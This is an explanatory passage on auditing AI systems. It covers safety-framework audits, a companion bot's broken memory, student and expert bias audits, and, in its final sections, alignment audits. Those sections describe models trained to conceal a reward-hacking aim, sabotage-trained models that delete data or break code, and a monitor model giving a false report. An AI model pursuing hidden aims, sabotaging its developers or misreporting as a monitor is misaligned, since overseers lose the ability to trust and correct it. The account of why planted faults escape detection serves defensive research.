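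Outsiders can also review the internal work. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive approved a risk report without judging whether the risk was low. The policy also provides for outsiders to examine the reasoning in a risk report and judge whether the company redacted too much from the public version. Anthropic must arrange this second review only if either a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions leave out important information, or the trust asks for it. The trust gained the power to request it, and to approve the reviewers, in April 2026, according to the company's log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026).

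A company that writes its own standard can also rewrite it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published several shortfalls. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either problem. Anthropic responded to the late evaluations partly by lengthening the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that hurried tests are worse. That may well be true, but it is still uncomfortable that the company moved a deadline it had missed. Outsiders can judge the change only because Anthropic published both the lapse and the reason.

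### What frontier developers have promised

Few developers have publicly committed to internal audits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on how each company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. They gave each company a percentage score on each of 65 criteria, most of them drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

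Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because its framework mentions "independent internal audit" as part of the company's general governance procedures. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether those audits would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedures. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25% on internal audit but 90% on external audit, because it promised annual audits by outsiders.

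The table gives the scores of five frontier developers and the state of their frameworks in mid-2026. The information on frameworks comes from the Future of Life Institute and, for Anthropic, its July policy.

| Developer | Internal audit | External audit | Framework in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | Regular internal review; roughly yearly outside review of procedure |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | No new version since April 2025; outside audits of security |
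| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | New version in April 2026, with no audit function |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | New version in April 2026, with no audit function |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | No new version since August 2025; no audit function |

The revisions changed very little. Anthropic's policy devotes one sentence to internal review and doesn't name a reviewer or specify a reporting line. The Future of Life Institute calls Anthropic's yearly outside review a positive change, but Stelling and colleagues had already credited the company with the same promise.

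Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure published promises, not what happens inside the companies. OpenAI scored zero for internal audit but 90% for its advisory group, and any of these companies may have internal auditors whom its framework doesn't mention. A zero for internal audit therefore means that outsiders have no published promise to hold the company to.

Not knowing what to do is a poor excuse for the low scores. Stelling and colleagues point out that although nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of frontier AI, banks and airlines have long had internal auditors. A company that matched the best promise any of the twelve had made on each risk governance criterion would score 75% in that area, while the median company scored 20%.

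Some promises have also become weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the internal bodies that oversee its framework with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. An internal auditor can't do much to check a promise that the company "may" do something, because the company keeps that promise whether or not it acts.

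### An AI companion's faulty memory

Logs and source code can reveal failures that users cannot notice. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, an AI companion they had built and nine of their colleagues had used for about a month. Companions like Lita say that they remember and understand their users and have changed through knowing them. Ikeda and Ishikawa compared such statements with the users' ratings and the system's records, then classed each as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

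Lita had three long-term memory stores: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and notes about how Lita itself was changing. In the last two, repetition was supposed to strengthen a memory. Each new entry started with a confidence of 0.3, and every later entry that matched it should have added 0.1. After four matches the entry would reach 0.7, and the system would treat it as settled. To find matches, the software split the entries at spaces and looked for at least three words in common. But the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match.

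All 586 entries in those two stores therefore stayed at a confidence of 0.3. The software was supposed to free up limited space by deleting the entries with the lowest confidence, but since every entry had the same confidence, it deleted the oldest. It discarded about 74% of its observations about users, and tended to discard the largest share for the people who talked to Lita most. Lita kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant, but 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

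The users could ask to see what Lita stored about them, but not what it had deleted. On average they rated its memory of past conversations at 67% of the scale, which was reasonable because the store of facts worked properly. They rated its understanding of their interests at 50%, although the store behind that understanding had lost most of its contents. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations, so they weren't simply fooled. Ikeda and Ishikawa leave open whether Lita understood anyone, because it could still use the observations it had kept.

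An outsider with black-box access might have noticed Lita forgetting things, but would have struggled to trace the problem to missing spaces. Ikeda and Ishikawa could have read the logs at any time, but access alone wasn't enough. One of them had compared Lita's descriptions of itself with the stored entries four months before the audit uncovered the fault. They found it only when they checked whether each part of the design had ever run.

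They then replayed Lita's notes about itself with a working test for matches, in which another AI model judged whether each new note was redundant. About a quarter of the notes merged with earlier ones, but only two became settled. This estimate is unreliable because two people who judged a sample of the same pairs agreed barely more often than chance.

Lita was a small research prototype, so its makers risked little by publishing an embarrassing result. A company that sells AI companions would have more to lose. It could fix the same fault quietly, and its customers might never learn that the product had been forgetting them.

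### How internal and external audits depend on each other

External auditors need the records that internal audits produce. METR could contest part of Anthropic's account of its July models because Anthropic had written a detailed risk report. If Lita's makers had kept only the source code, an outsider could have found the faulty test but could not have counted the lost memories. Raji and colleagues describe internal audits as a source of material for outside auditors, not as a replacement for them.

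Internal auditors also need outsiders, partly because outsiders ask questions that don't occur to the staff. Raji and colleagues cite an external audit that found facial analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Any company with a similar product then knows what to test. Twitter studied its image cropping after users complained about it. Outsiders also make it harder for a company to bury a finding. An internal audit that no outsider can check may be very useful to the engineers, but it gives the public little reason to trust the product.

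Stelling and colleagues found more commitments to external audits than to internal ones, which is odd because outside reviewers who visit once a year depend on someone having kept good records between visits. Without those records, the reviewers will probably spend much of their visit working out what happened.

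## The five steps, followed through one small audit

An audit doesn't have to be large. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, but in the summer of 2024 two American teenagers audited a TikTok filter in three days. They followed a five-step procedure that researchers, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, had devised for teaching high school students to evaluate AI systems. Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps*, list the steps:

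1. Develop a hypothesis about how the system behaves.
2. Generate a set of inputs that can test the hypothesis.
3. Run the test and record the outputs.
4. Analyse the data.
5. Report the results.

The researchers drew the five steps from audits by experts and from studies of ordinary users who had found problems in software. For the expert audits, they relied heavily on a review of audit methods that one of them, Metaxa, had written with colleagues at three other universities. They call the steps "a general blueprint of one common process" and acknowledge that some auditors work differently.

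The researchers also learned from earlier workshops. In the first one, they asked students to find cases where TikTok filters went wrong. The students found some, but they drew conclusions ad hoc and didn't collect data methodically. In the next round the researchers taught the first four steps, then added the report to emphasise the social purpose of an audit. Students in these early workshops tested about five images each. By the summer, the researchers were asking for at least 30.

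### The red-hair filter

The filters use generative AI to redraw a photograph according to a written prompt. Fourteen students aged 14 and 15 designed their own with Effect House, TikTok's software for making filters, and then audited each other's. Morales-Navarro and colleagues describe how a pair they call Ishmael and Ziyi audited a filter that their classmates had designed to give people red hair, red clothes and a cloudy sky in the background. The researchers picked this pair as the most promising of the three groups they had recorded, so the audit is probably better than a typical one.

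Ishmael and Ziyi began by playing with the filter. Ziyi tried it on the sample photographs in Effect House and on pictures of herself from different angles, and noticed that it turned everyone into a woman. Ishmael tried it on himself and got a light-skinned woman with blush and red nails. They settled on the hypothesis that the filter always makes people look female and that it exaggerates feminine features. Because of the word "always", a single output that still looked like a man would refute the first part.

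The researchers found that choosing inputs was one of the hardest steps for students, so they gave each group a grid with two axes to label. Ishmael and Ziyi put gender on one axis and hair length on the other, because Ziyi pointed out that people associate hair length with gender. If all their long-haired people had been women, they couldn't have told whether the filter was responding to gender or hair length. An educator asked whether they wanted non-binary people as well, and they added some. They also looked for a range of skin colours, although their hypothesis didn't mention race. They ended up with 33 photographs.

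Ziyi ran the photographs through the filter and put each output beside its original in a table. After they had discussed the first two pairs, Ishmael noted any changes in hairstyle, clothes, gender or skin tone. In the first output, the filter had changed a white tank top into a long-sleeved red and white shirt and added blush, red lipstick and breasts. Taking such notes is a form of analysis, so the third and fourth steps overlapped.

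Every output looked female and, according to the pair, had blush, tanned skin and "eurocentric" features. Only 75% had red hair, so the filter produced features its designers hadn't asked for more consistently than the red hair it was meant to add. Ishmael and Ziyi presented their hypothesis, choice of inputs and findings to the designers in a humorous TikTok video.

The auditors gave their inputs as 60% male, 30% female and 30% non-binary, which adds up to 120%. They may have counted some people twice, or written 30% instead of 10% for the last figure. The 75% for red hair can't be right either if it refers to all 33 images, because 24 images would be 73% and 25 would be 76%. The 26% for changed hairstyles has the same problem.

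None of this affects the finding that every output looked female. But the number of women among the inputs matters, because a woman who still looks like a woman after filtering is no evidence that the filter changes anyone's gender. If 30% is correct, about 10 of the photographs showed women, and only the other 23 or so tested that claim. The analysis needs to cover how strongly that many cases without an exception support the word "always".

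### What a stronger audit would add

The researchers thought that about 30 tests per group were too few for strong conclusions, so in the second week they had the students work together on a single audit of the image model built into Effect House. *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group tested the hypothesis that the model reinforces gender and race stereotypes about occupations. The students chose 25 occupations and wrote four prompts for each, such as "a tired carpenter". They tried every prompt on 12 photographs, making 1,200 tests, and kept the software's settings the same throughout.

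This larger audit also helps explain the red-hair filter's results. Half the people in the 12 photographs were women, and the researchers labelled 41% of the outputs female, 55% male and the rest ambiguous. The underlying model therefore doesn't turn everyone into a woman, so the cause was probably something in the classmates' prompt. Ishmael and Ziyi could have checked this by running their 33 photographs through a second filter that asked only for the cloudy sky. If the men had stayed men, the request for red hair or red clothes would have been the likely cause.

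A stronger audit would also have more than one person judge each image. Ishmael wrote most of the notes, and another observer might have disagreed with him. In the second week, three of the researchers each labelled the same 240 outputs. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a face had become more masculine, more feminine or neither, and 50% on whether the skin had become lighter or darker. They then switched to the simpler questions of whether the person now appeared to be of a different gender or a different race, and agreement rose to 81% for gender and 82.5% for race.

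This supports one half of Ishmael and Ziyi's hypothesis better than the other. Careful observers can mostly agree on whether a man now looks like a woman, but "exaggerates feminine features" and a change in skin tone are much harder to judge. Ziyi handled a similar problem well in the second week, when other students wanted to count how many faces looked "older" and she suggested counting wrinkles and grey hair instead.

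The students' results were often close to the researchers'. One pair found that 91.7% of the carpenters were men, and the researchers counted 94%. For rappers, a student and the researchers both got 96%. But another pair reported that every priest was a man, while the researchers counted 83%. Morales-Navarro and colleagues conclude that the students' findings were credible. That seems fair for the direction of the bias, but less so for its size.

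### The same steps in an expert audit

The Pennsylvania team explained the steps using an audit of Google's image search that Metaxa had led. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) followed up a 2015 audit by other researchers, which had found that women were underrepresented in the results for many occupations. Metaxa's team hypothesized that the search results would reflect gender and racial biases.

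They chose 100 occupations as inputs, including some with a balanced workforce and some without. A program searched for each one and saved the top 100 images, which gave them up to 10,000 images, about 300 times as many as Ishmael and Ziyi had. They paid online workers to label the gender and race of the people pictured, and compared the labels with American labour statistics for 2020.

Women and people of colour were underrepresented in the search results. For an occupation in which half the workers were women, women made up 42% of the people shown. For an occupation in which 22% of workers were people of colour, people of colour made up 16% of those shown. The results for gender had hardly improved since 2015.

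Ishmael and Ziyi didn't need labour statistics, because they could compare each output with the original photograph. A search for "carpenter" has no original, so Metaxa and colleagues had to decide what unbiased results would look like. The actual workforce is a reasonable benchmark, but not the only one. Results that matched it would still show mostly men for jobs that mostly men do, and someone who wants search results to encourage girls into those jobs might call that biased.

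The choice matters because the pictures may influence people. In a second study, Metaxa and colleagues showed participants search results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked what they thought of the occupation and whether they would feel they belonged in it. The answers depended on the proportions and on the participants' own race and gender.

### Twitter users and compliance auditors

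Other auditors follow a different order. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which ordinary people investigated a system they already used. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for checking whether a system complies with a law or standard. The table compares both sequences with the five steps.

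| Five-step model | User-led audit | Assurance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a hypothesis | Notice a problem | Learn what the system is and does |
| Generate inputs | Tell other people | Review documents from the auditee |
| Run the test | Form hypotheses and test them | Verify the evidence |
| Analyse the data | Seek a remedy | Publish a report |
| Report the results | – | Certify the outcome |

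The investigation of Twitter's image cropping was a user-led audit. In September 2020 a white researcher posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a black colleague's face. Twitter's preview cut out the colleague and showed only the researcher. He posted a mirror image of the screenshot and got the same result, and other users began to experiment. One of them put Senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the result might be due to McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

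The steps overlapped because thousands of people were involved. Some were proposing new explanations while others were still testing old ones on pictures of cartoon characters and dogs. This approach can find problems that a formal audit misses. Twitter had tested the cropping software for bias before launching it and had missed the problem.

User-led audits start with publicity, which the five steps leave until last. Early publicity attracts more testers, but it can also spread an accusation that nobody has tested. Shen and colleagues describe how business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that wouldn't buy advertising. Almost 700 lawsuits followed, and none succeeded, partly for lack of scientific evidence. By contrast, users of Booking.com correctly noticed that a hotel with the lowest marks in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. They received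 little attention, though the site eventually lowered its minimum score to 1.

Sometimes one example is enough to show that an AI system has a problem. When Google Photos labelled black people as "gorillas", nobody needed to measure how often it did so, or whether it did the same to white people. The five steps are more useful for claims about patterns, which require comparisons.

Users who go looking for problems don't necessarily start with a hypothesis either. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to report harmful behaviour by algorithms over two weeks and received 160 reports. Participants used their own experience to decide where to look, tried to make sense of what they saw, and then thought about remedies. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, told 17 teenagers to "break" an image generator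 and two Google search features. The teenagers' hypotheses became more developed after a 15-minute lesson on AI bias. Beginners may well find it natural to explore first and form a hypothesis later, as Ishmael and Ziyi did when they played with the filter.

An assurance auditor forms no hypothesis, because fixed criteria determine what to check. Lam and colleagues, all affiliated with the auditing firm BABL AI, wrote 14 criteria for audits under New York City's hiring law. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, three concern who is accountable for bias, and three concern whether the auditee has assessed the risks. The law explicitly requires only the calculation, but the researchers doubt that anyone can rely on it without the other six criteria. The auditee does the calculation and submits it with supporting documents. The auditor then verifies the evidence, perhaps by watching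 an employee repeat the calculation, and decides whether the system passes.

Lam and colleagues prefer this to having auditors run the tests themselves. It is efficient when a company uses hundreds of algorithms, and they argue that auditors may find it hard to judge their own tests impartially. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. The efficiency argument is more convincing than the one about impartiality, since a second auditor could review the first one's tests without relying on the auditee's.

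If an assurance auditor had examined the red-hair filter, the classmates would have submitted their own tests. An auditor whose criteria covered only race could have passed the filter without noticing that it turned men into women. Ishmael and Ziyi, however, could have tested a thousand photographs without learning whether anyone at TikTok was responsible for fixing such faults. Lam and colleagues wouldn't count the teenagers' work as an audit, because they reserve the word for work by examiners with formal access to the system. That definition would also exclude much of the journalism and academic research that made AI auditing well known.

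### When the steps become a cycle

If the auditee fixes a fault, someone needs to test the system again. In 2020, Google announced that it had corrected a bias in its translation software, which tended to assign stereotyped genders to professions when translating from languages without gendered pronouns. Shen and colleagues note that the problem reappeared in other languages in 2021, so repeating the original test would not have been enough. Suppose Ishmael and Ziyi's classmates rewrote their prompt. The pair could reuse the 33 photographs to check whether the old fault was gone, but they would also need new ones, in case the classmates had adjusted the prompt until it gave correct results for those particular faces.

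A finding can also suggest the next hypothesis. At the start of the second week, Ishmael and another student, Kayden, were experimenting with a photograph of a black woman. The prompt "tennis player" made her white, and "basketball player" turned her into a black man. This led to the group's hypothesis about occupations. While analysing the 1,200 outputs, a student called Horacio noticed that some prompts hadn't changed anyone's gender. When he reran them at full strength instead of half, the changes appeared.

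Five of the six groups of students also reported changes in how old people looked, which their hypothesis hadn't covered. The researchers checked and found that signs of age had changed in 47% of the outputs, and apparent race in only 13%. Strictly speaking, the claim about age still needs its own test, with photographs chosen for the purpose, because the students got the idea from the same images that the researchers used to check it.

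The steps overlapped and fed into one another, according to *Developing the Five Steps of Algorithm Auditing for K-12 Artificial Intelligence Education* (Yu, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), a research poster about the same workshop. Students formed hypotheses after already auditing some filters, and started their analysis while still testing. The Pennsylvania team therefore suggested reflection as a possible sixth step, though its later papers still list five.

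The students chose occupations partly by drawing on stereotypes they knew, such as the Italian chef, and argued about whether this was racist. Starting from known stereotypes was a sensible way to look for them, but it could have led the students to miss biases they hadn't thought of. They also sometimes read a lot into a single image. For example, when the model gave the actress Lupita Nyong'o a neck tattoo, a student took it to represent the shackles of slavery.

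Reflection is probably most useful before the report, while the auditors can still correct a mistake or run another test. In the procedure that Raji and colleagues designed for developers, it comes late, but before the auditors write their summary. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, also put it before the report, in a sequence for users who audit with the help of AI agents. One agent proposes prompts and another picks out possible failures in the outputs. The user reflects on these before a third agent drafts the report, and the developer's staff later review the combined findings of many users. If Ishmael and Ziyi had checked their figures again before filming, they might have noticed that their inputs added up to 120%.

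## Step one: forming a hypothesis

"The hiring tool is unfair" is a worry and not yet a hypothesis, because no test could show it to be false. Whatever the tool does, a critic can find some group that fares worse, and the vendor can find some measure on which it looks fine. To make the worry testable, an auditor has to specify five things:

1. the system and its version
2. the attribute or condition that might make a difference
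3. the behaviour the auditor expects
4. what to compare that behaviour with
5. the standard that makes the result matter

Head and Metaxa teach a similar list: an attribute such as race or age, a topic such as housing, a platform to examine, and a social or legal standard to judge it by. The list should also include the model version, because developers often retrain their models.

Suppose an auditor is examining version 3.1 of a tool that screens applications for warehouse jobs, and the worry is about women. It could become any of these hypotheses:

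| Hypothesis | Comparison | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The tool passes women at less than 0.8 times the rate for men | Women and men who really applied | The four-fifths rule |
| The tool gives an application a lower score if it carries a woman's name | Matched pairs, alike except for the name | The same application should get the same score |
| The tool rejects a larger share of capable women than of capable men | Women and men who would do the job well | Equally able people should have an equal chance |

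Any of these could be true while the others are false. Suppose the tool ignores names but marks people down for gaps in employment, and more women than men have taken time off to look after children. An auditor who tested only matched pairs, changing just the name on each application, would find no difference, but the tool could still pass far fewer women. If people with gaps work just as well as everyone else, it would probably also reject a larger share of capable women than of capable men.

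The hypothesis about capable women is the hardest to test, because an employer seldom finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The choice of standard can decide what an audit finds. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published a study of software that American health systems used to help decide which patients should get extra care. Its risk scores predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who judged it by how accurately it predicted cost would have passed it. But according to Head and Metaxa's summary of the study, the software gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients because it used cost as a proxy for need.

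Some invented numbers show how both findings can be true. Suppose a group of Black patients and a group of white patients all have the same score, and care for each group later costs an average of $10,000 a person. The score predicts cost equally well for both groups. But the white patients average four chronic illnesses and the Black patients average five, so the health system spends $2,500 per illness on the white patients and $2,000 on the Black patients. A score that predicts spending correctly will reproduce this gap, so a Black patient will have to be sicker than a white patient to qualify for the same help.

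Cost would be a sensible standard for an insurer planning next year's budget. Illness is clearly a better standard for deciding who needs care, though it isn't perfect. People who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnosed illnesses could understate how sick they are. The auditor has to choose a standard that fits the decision the score is used for.

### Exploring and confirming

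In exploratory work, an auditor looks for patterns in a system that might be worth testing. In confirmatory work, the auditor tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, using data that played no part in suggesting it. Both are useful, but an auditor who confuses them will report many patterns that arose by chance.

For example, suppose a hiring tool treats all groups equally. An auditor compares its treatment of 20 unrelated groups with its treatment of everyone else, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. If the alarm is about left-handed people, and the auditor uses the same data to prove that the tool discriminates against them, the claim will look well supported, but the alarm would recur only one time in 20 on fresh data.

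The auditor should fix the wording and the standard, as well as the general idea, before testing. Otherwise the auditor can change "women" to "women over 40", or a tolerance of five percentage points to three, until the results support the hypothesis. Even an honest auditor can do this out of curiosity about the data. A simple precaution is to write the hypothesis down, date it and leave a copy with someone outside the audit. That person shouldn't be the auditee, who might prepare for the test.

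In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how often auditors report false patterns when they skip the confirmation. They had AI agents look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English, or an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. The agents used five existing methods, none of which included a statistical test, and reported the patterns they judged to be real. The researchers then tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries, and estimated that 40% to 100% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

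The remedy was to spend half the queries exploring and the other half retesting the results, then keep only the patterns with strong enough evidence. This cut the share of false patterns to roughly the researchers' 10% target. But with the same total number of queries, the agents ended up with 36% fewer true patterns on average. The researchers suspected that the filter was stricter than necessary, because it had to allow in advance for the largest number of hypotheses the agents might test. Madras and colleagues recovered some of this loss with a method called DISCO, which adjusts the filter to the number of hypotheses actually tested. In its standard form, the agent that chooses the next hypothesis sees only a coarse grade of the evidence so far, and never the target model's answers, so it can't tailor a hypothesis to them.

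A 40% error rate is terrible for an auditor, and accepting 36% fewer discoveries to avoid it seems reasonable. The choice is less obvious for a developer who wants leads to follow up and can easily discard the bad ones.

### How Twitter's cropping became a hypothesis

In September 2020, Twitter users did exploratory work by posting pictures to test the cropping software. Shen and colleagues report that users swapped politicians' ties and tried different background colours and levels of contrast.

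One user ran 92 trials with face photographs from a research collection. Each trial showed a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person on a plain white background. The software favoured the black faces, the opposite of what the screenshots had suggested.

Three Twitter employees then carried out a much larger study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). The software scored every part of a picture for how likely people were to look at it, then centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. The researchers asked whether that point would fall on some groups more often than others when a picture showed two people. Their standard was demographic parity, which here means that the point should fall on each group about half the time.

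The researchers took photographs of celebrities and sorted them into black women, black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side, and recorded which person the software picked. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, enough to estimate each percentage to within about one point. The software strongly favoured women over men and, to a lesser degree, white people over black people. When a white woman was paired with a black man, for example, the software picked the white woman 63.5% of the time, so the rate for black men was 0.57 times the rate for white women.

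Yee and colleagues also tested rival explanations. Scaling all the photographs to the same height made no real difference. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for women over men remained, but the preference for white women over black women shrank and the preference for white men over black men reversed.

So the effect of race depended partly on what surrounded the face. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. That would also explain why the user's 92 trials on a white background gave the opposite result. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and add that it wouldn't excuse the disparity. Still, it suggests that the hypothesis "the software prefers white faces" was incomplete because it left out the background. "The software prefers white faces on dark backgrounds" would have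 fitted both sets of results.

A separate complaint got less support. In January 2019 a user had noticed a preview that cut off the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Few other users joined the complaint, and hardly any tested it. When Yee and colleagues examined 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, they found that the software missed the head in at most three photographs in each group, usually because it had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. This is fairly good evidence against a general tendency to focus on women's bodies, though a sample that small could miss a problem that occurs only rarely.

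Twitter had promised to rely less on the software in October 2020, a month before the researchers collected their photographs. By May 2021 it had dropped this kind of cropping for all users. Yee and colleagues supported the decision, mainly because even software that favoured every group equally would still be deciding how people appeared in their own posts. The hypothesis was worth testing, but it left out this part of the problem, which the researchers' percentages couldn't measure.

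### When nobody knows what to look for

Twitter's users began with something they had seen, but in an alignment audit, the auditor searches a model for unwanted aims or behaviour without knowing what they are or whether any exist. The model might flatter its users, favour one country's interests or sabotage its developer's work. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be fine, or the auditor may not have thought of the right hypothesis.

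Researchers can test how good auditors are by hiding a fault in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Samuel Marks and colleagues. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue an aim and keep it secret when questioned. The aim was a form of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored instead of giving good answers. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

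That was encouraging, because it showed that people can find a concealed aim without being given a description of it. But the exercise involved only one model and four teams. If we treat the teams as four equal attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Anyone playing such a game can also expect that there is something to find, which a real auditor can't. The teams couldn't repeat the exercise, because they now knew the answer.

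### Agents that form and test hypotheses

Researchers can run AI agents on the same model many times, because the agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, describes an agent that played the same game. In one successful run, the agent noticed signs inside the model that the model recommended bottled water too often, questioned the model to check, and was right. Agents working alone under realistic conditions found the hidden aim only 13% of the time. They tended to fix on an early hypothesis and stop considering others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Even that rate may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers had developed it on the game they used to test it.

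AuditBench is a broader test in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, each by four training methods, to make 56 models. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. An agent questioned each model, then submitted ten predictions about what was wrong, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

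The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents may well do better, but the reasons it failed are still informative. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was fairly easy, while coming up with the right one was hard. For example, one planted behaviour was to become drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Some agents mistook this for ordinary flattery, even though they had summaries that directly described the rising enthusiasm.

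A good clue could lead agents to the right hypothesis. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. Few agents thought to test for this. But when agents had the models write the user's side of a conversation, the imaginary users often claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue suggested comparing how the models treated Anthropic's researchers and other users, and agents then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

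People can also supply the hypotheses. Anthropic released the tool Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*. Each test starts from a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation that might bring out bad behaviour. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools the model under test tries to use, and a judge model scores the resulting conversation. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026.

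Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains how researchers write the seeds. They spend most of their time brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They try rough drafts on a few models, drop redundant or unclear drafts, and read the conversations to see whether the auditor model behaved as intended. By January 2026 the collection had 181 seeds, including some about AI agents colluding with one another.

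A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic therefore rewrote seeds to sound more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor model redo implausible messages. Together these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But some opportunities for misbehaviour became so inconspicuous that models apparently missed them, in which case their good behaviour doesn't show that they would resist a temptation they noticed.

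Petri's seeds can also narrow an audit. In AuditBench, agents who could read summaries of Petri's conversations succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly less often than agents without them. They were much better at spotting models that deferred to users' mistakes, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But they were worse at spotting models with a strong concern for animal welfare, succeeding in 37 runs instead of 60. In half of the runs where agents read the summaries, they tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries hardly ever raised. Someone else's hypotheses are useful, but it is probably better to explore before reading them.

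### Saboteurs and false alarms

An agent that reports a fault in every model will flag every faulty one. AuditBench did little to discourage this, because it did not penalize an agent for nine wrong predictions if the tenth was right. To measure false alarms properly, researchers need to include models with no planted fault.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without such training. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 seeds. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were trained to sabotage, and classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

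The researcher was more than 97% confident that the saboteurs were saboteurs, and put the chance that either benign model was a saboteur at below 50%. Some of the benign models' behavior was still suspicious. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a plainly false report, which a real audit would have had to follow up.

Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had scored nearly all the incriminating conversations correctly, but they were hard to spot among thousands of others, many with milder misbehaviour. The human researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This suggests that an audit report should include the worst cases as well as the averages.

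These saboteurs were easy to detect because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Two benign models are also too few to estimate how often the method raises a false alarm, and that rate matters a lot if hidden aims are rare. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden aim, and that an audit catches 75% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag about 7 or 8 models that have a hidden aim and 99 that don't, so only 7% of the flagged models would have one.

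### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

All these success rates come from tests on faults that researchers planted, and it's far from clear that the rates apply to faults that arise by accident. Anthropic concedes in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that evaluations like Petri are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

AuditBench shows that the way a fault is planted strongly affects how often agents find it. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, while the hardest had learned from examples of it and then had tougher training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a model with a natural fault would resemble more. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults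 are generally easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model.

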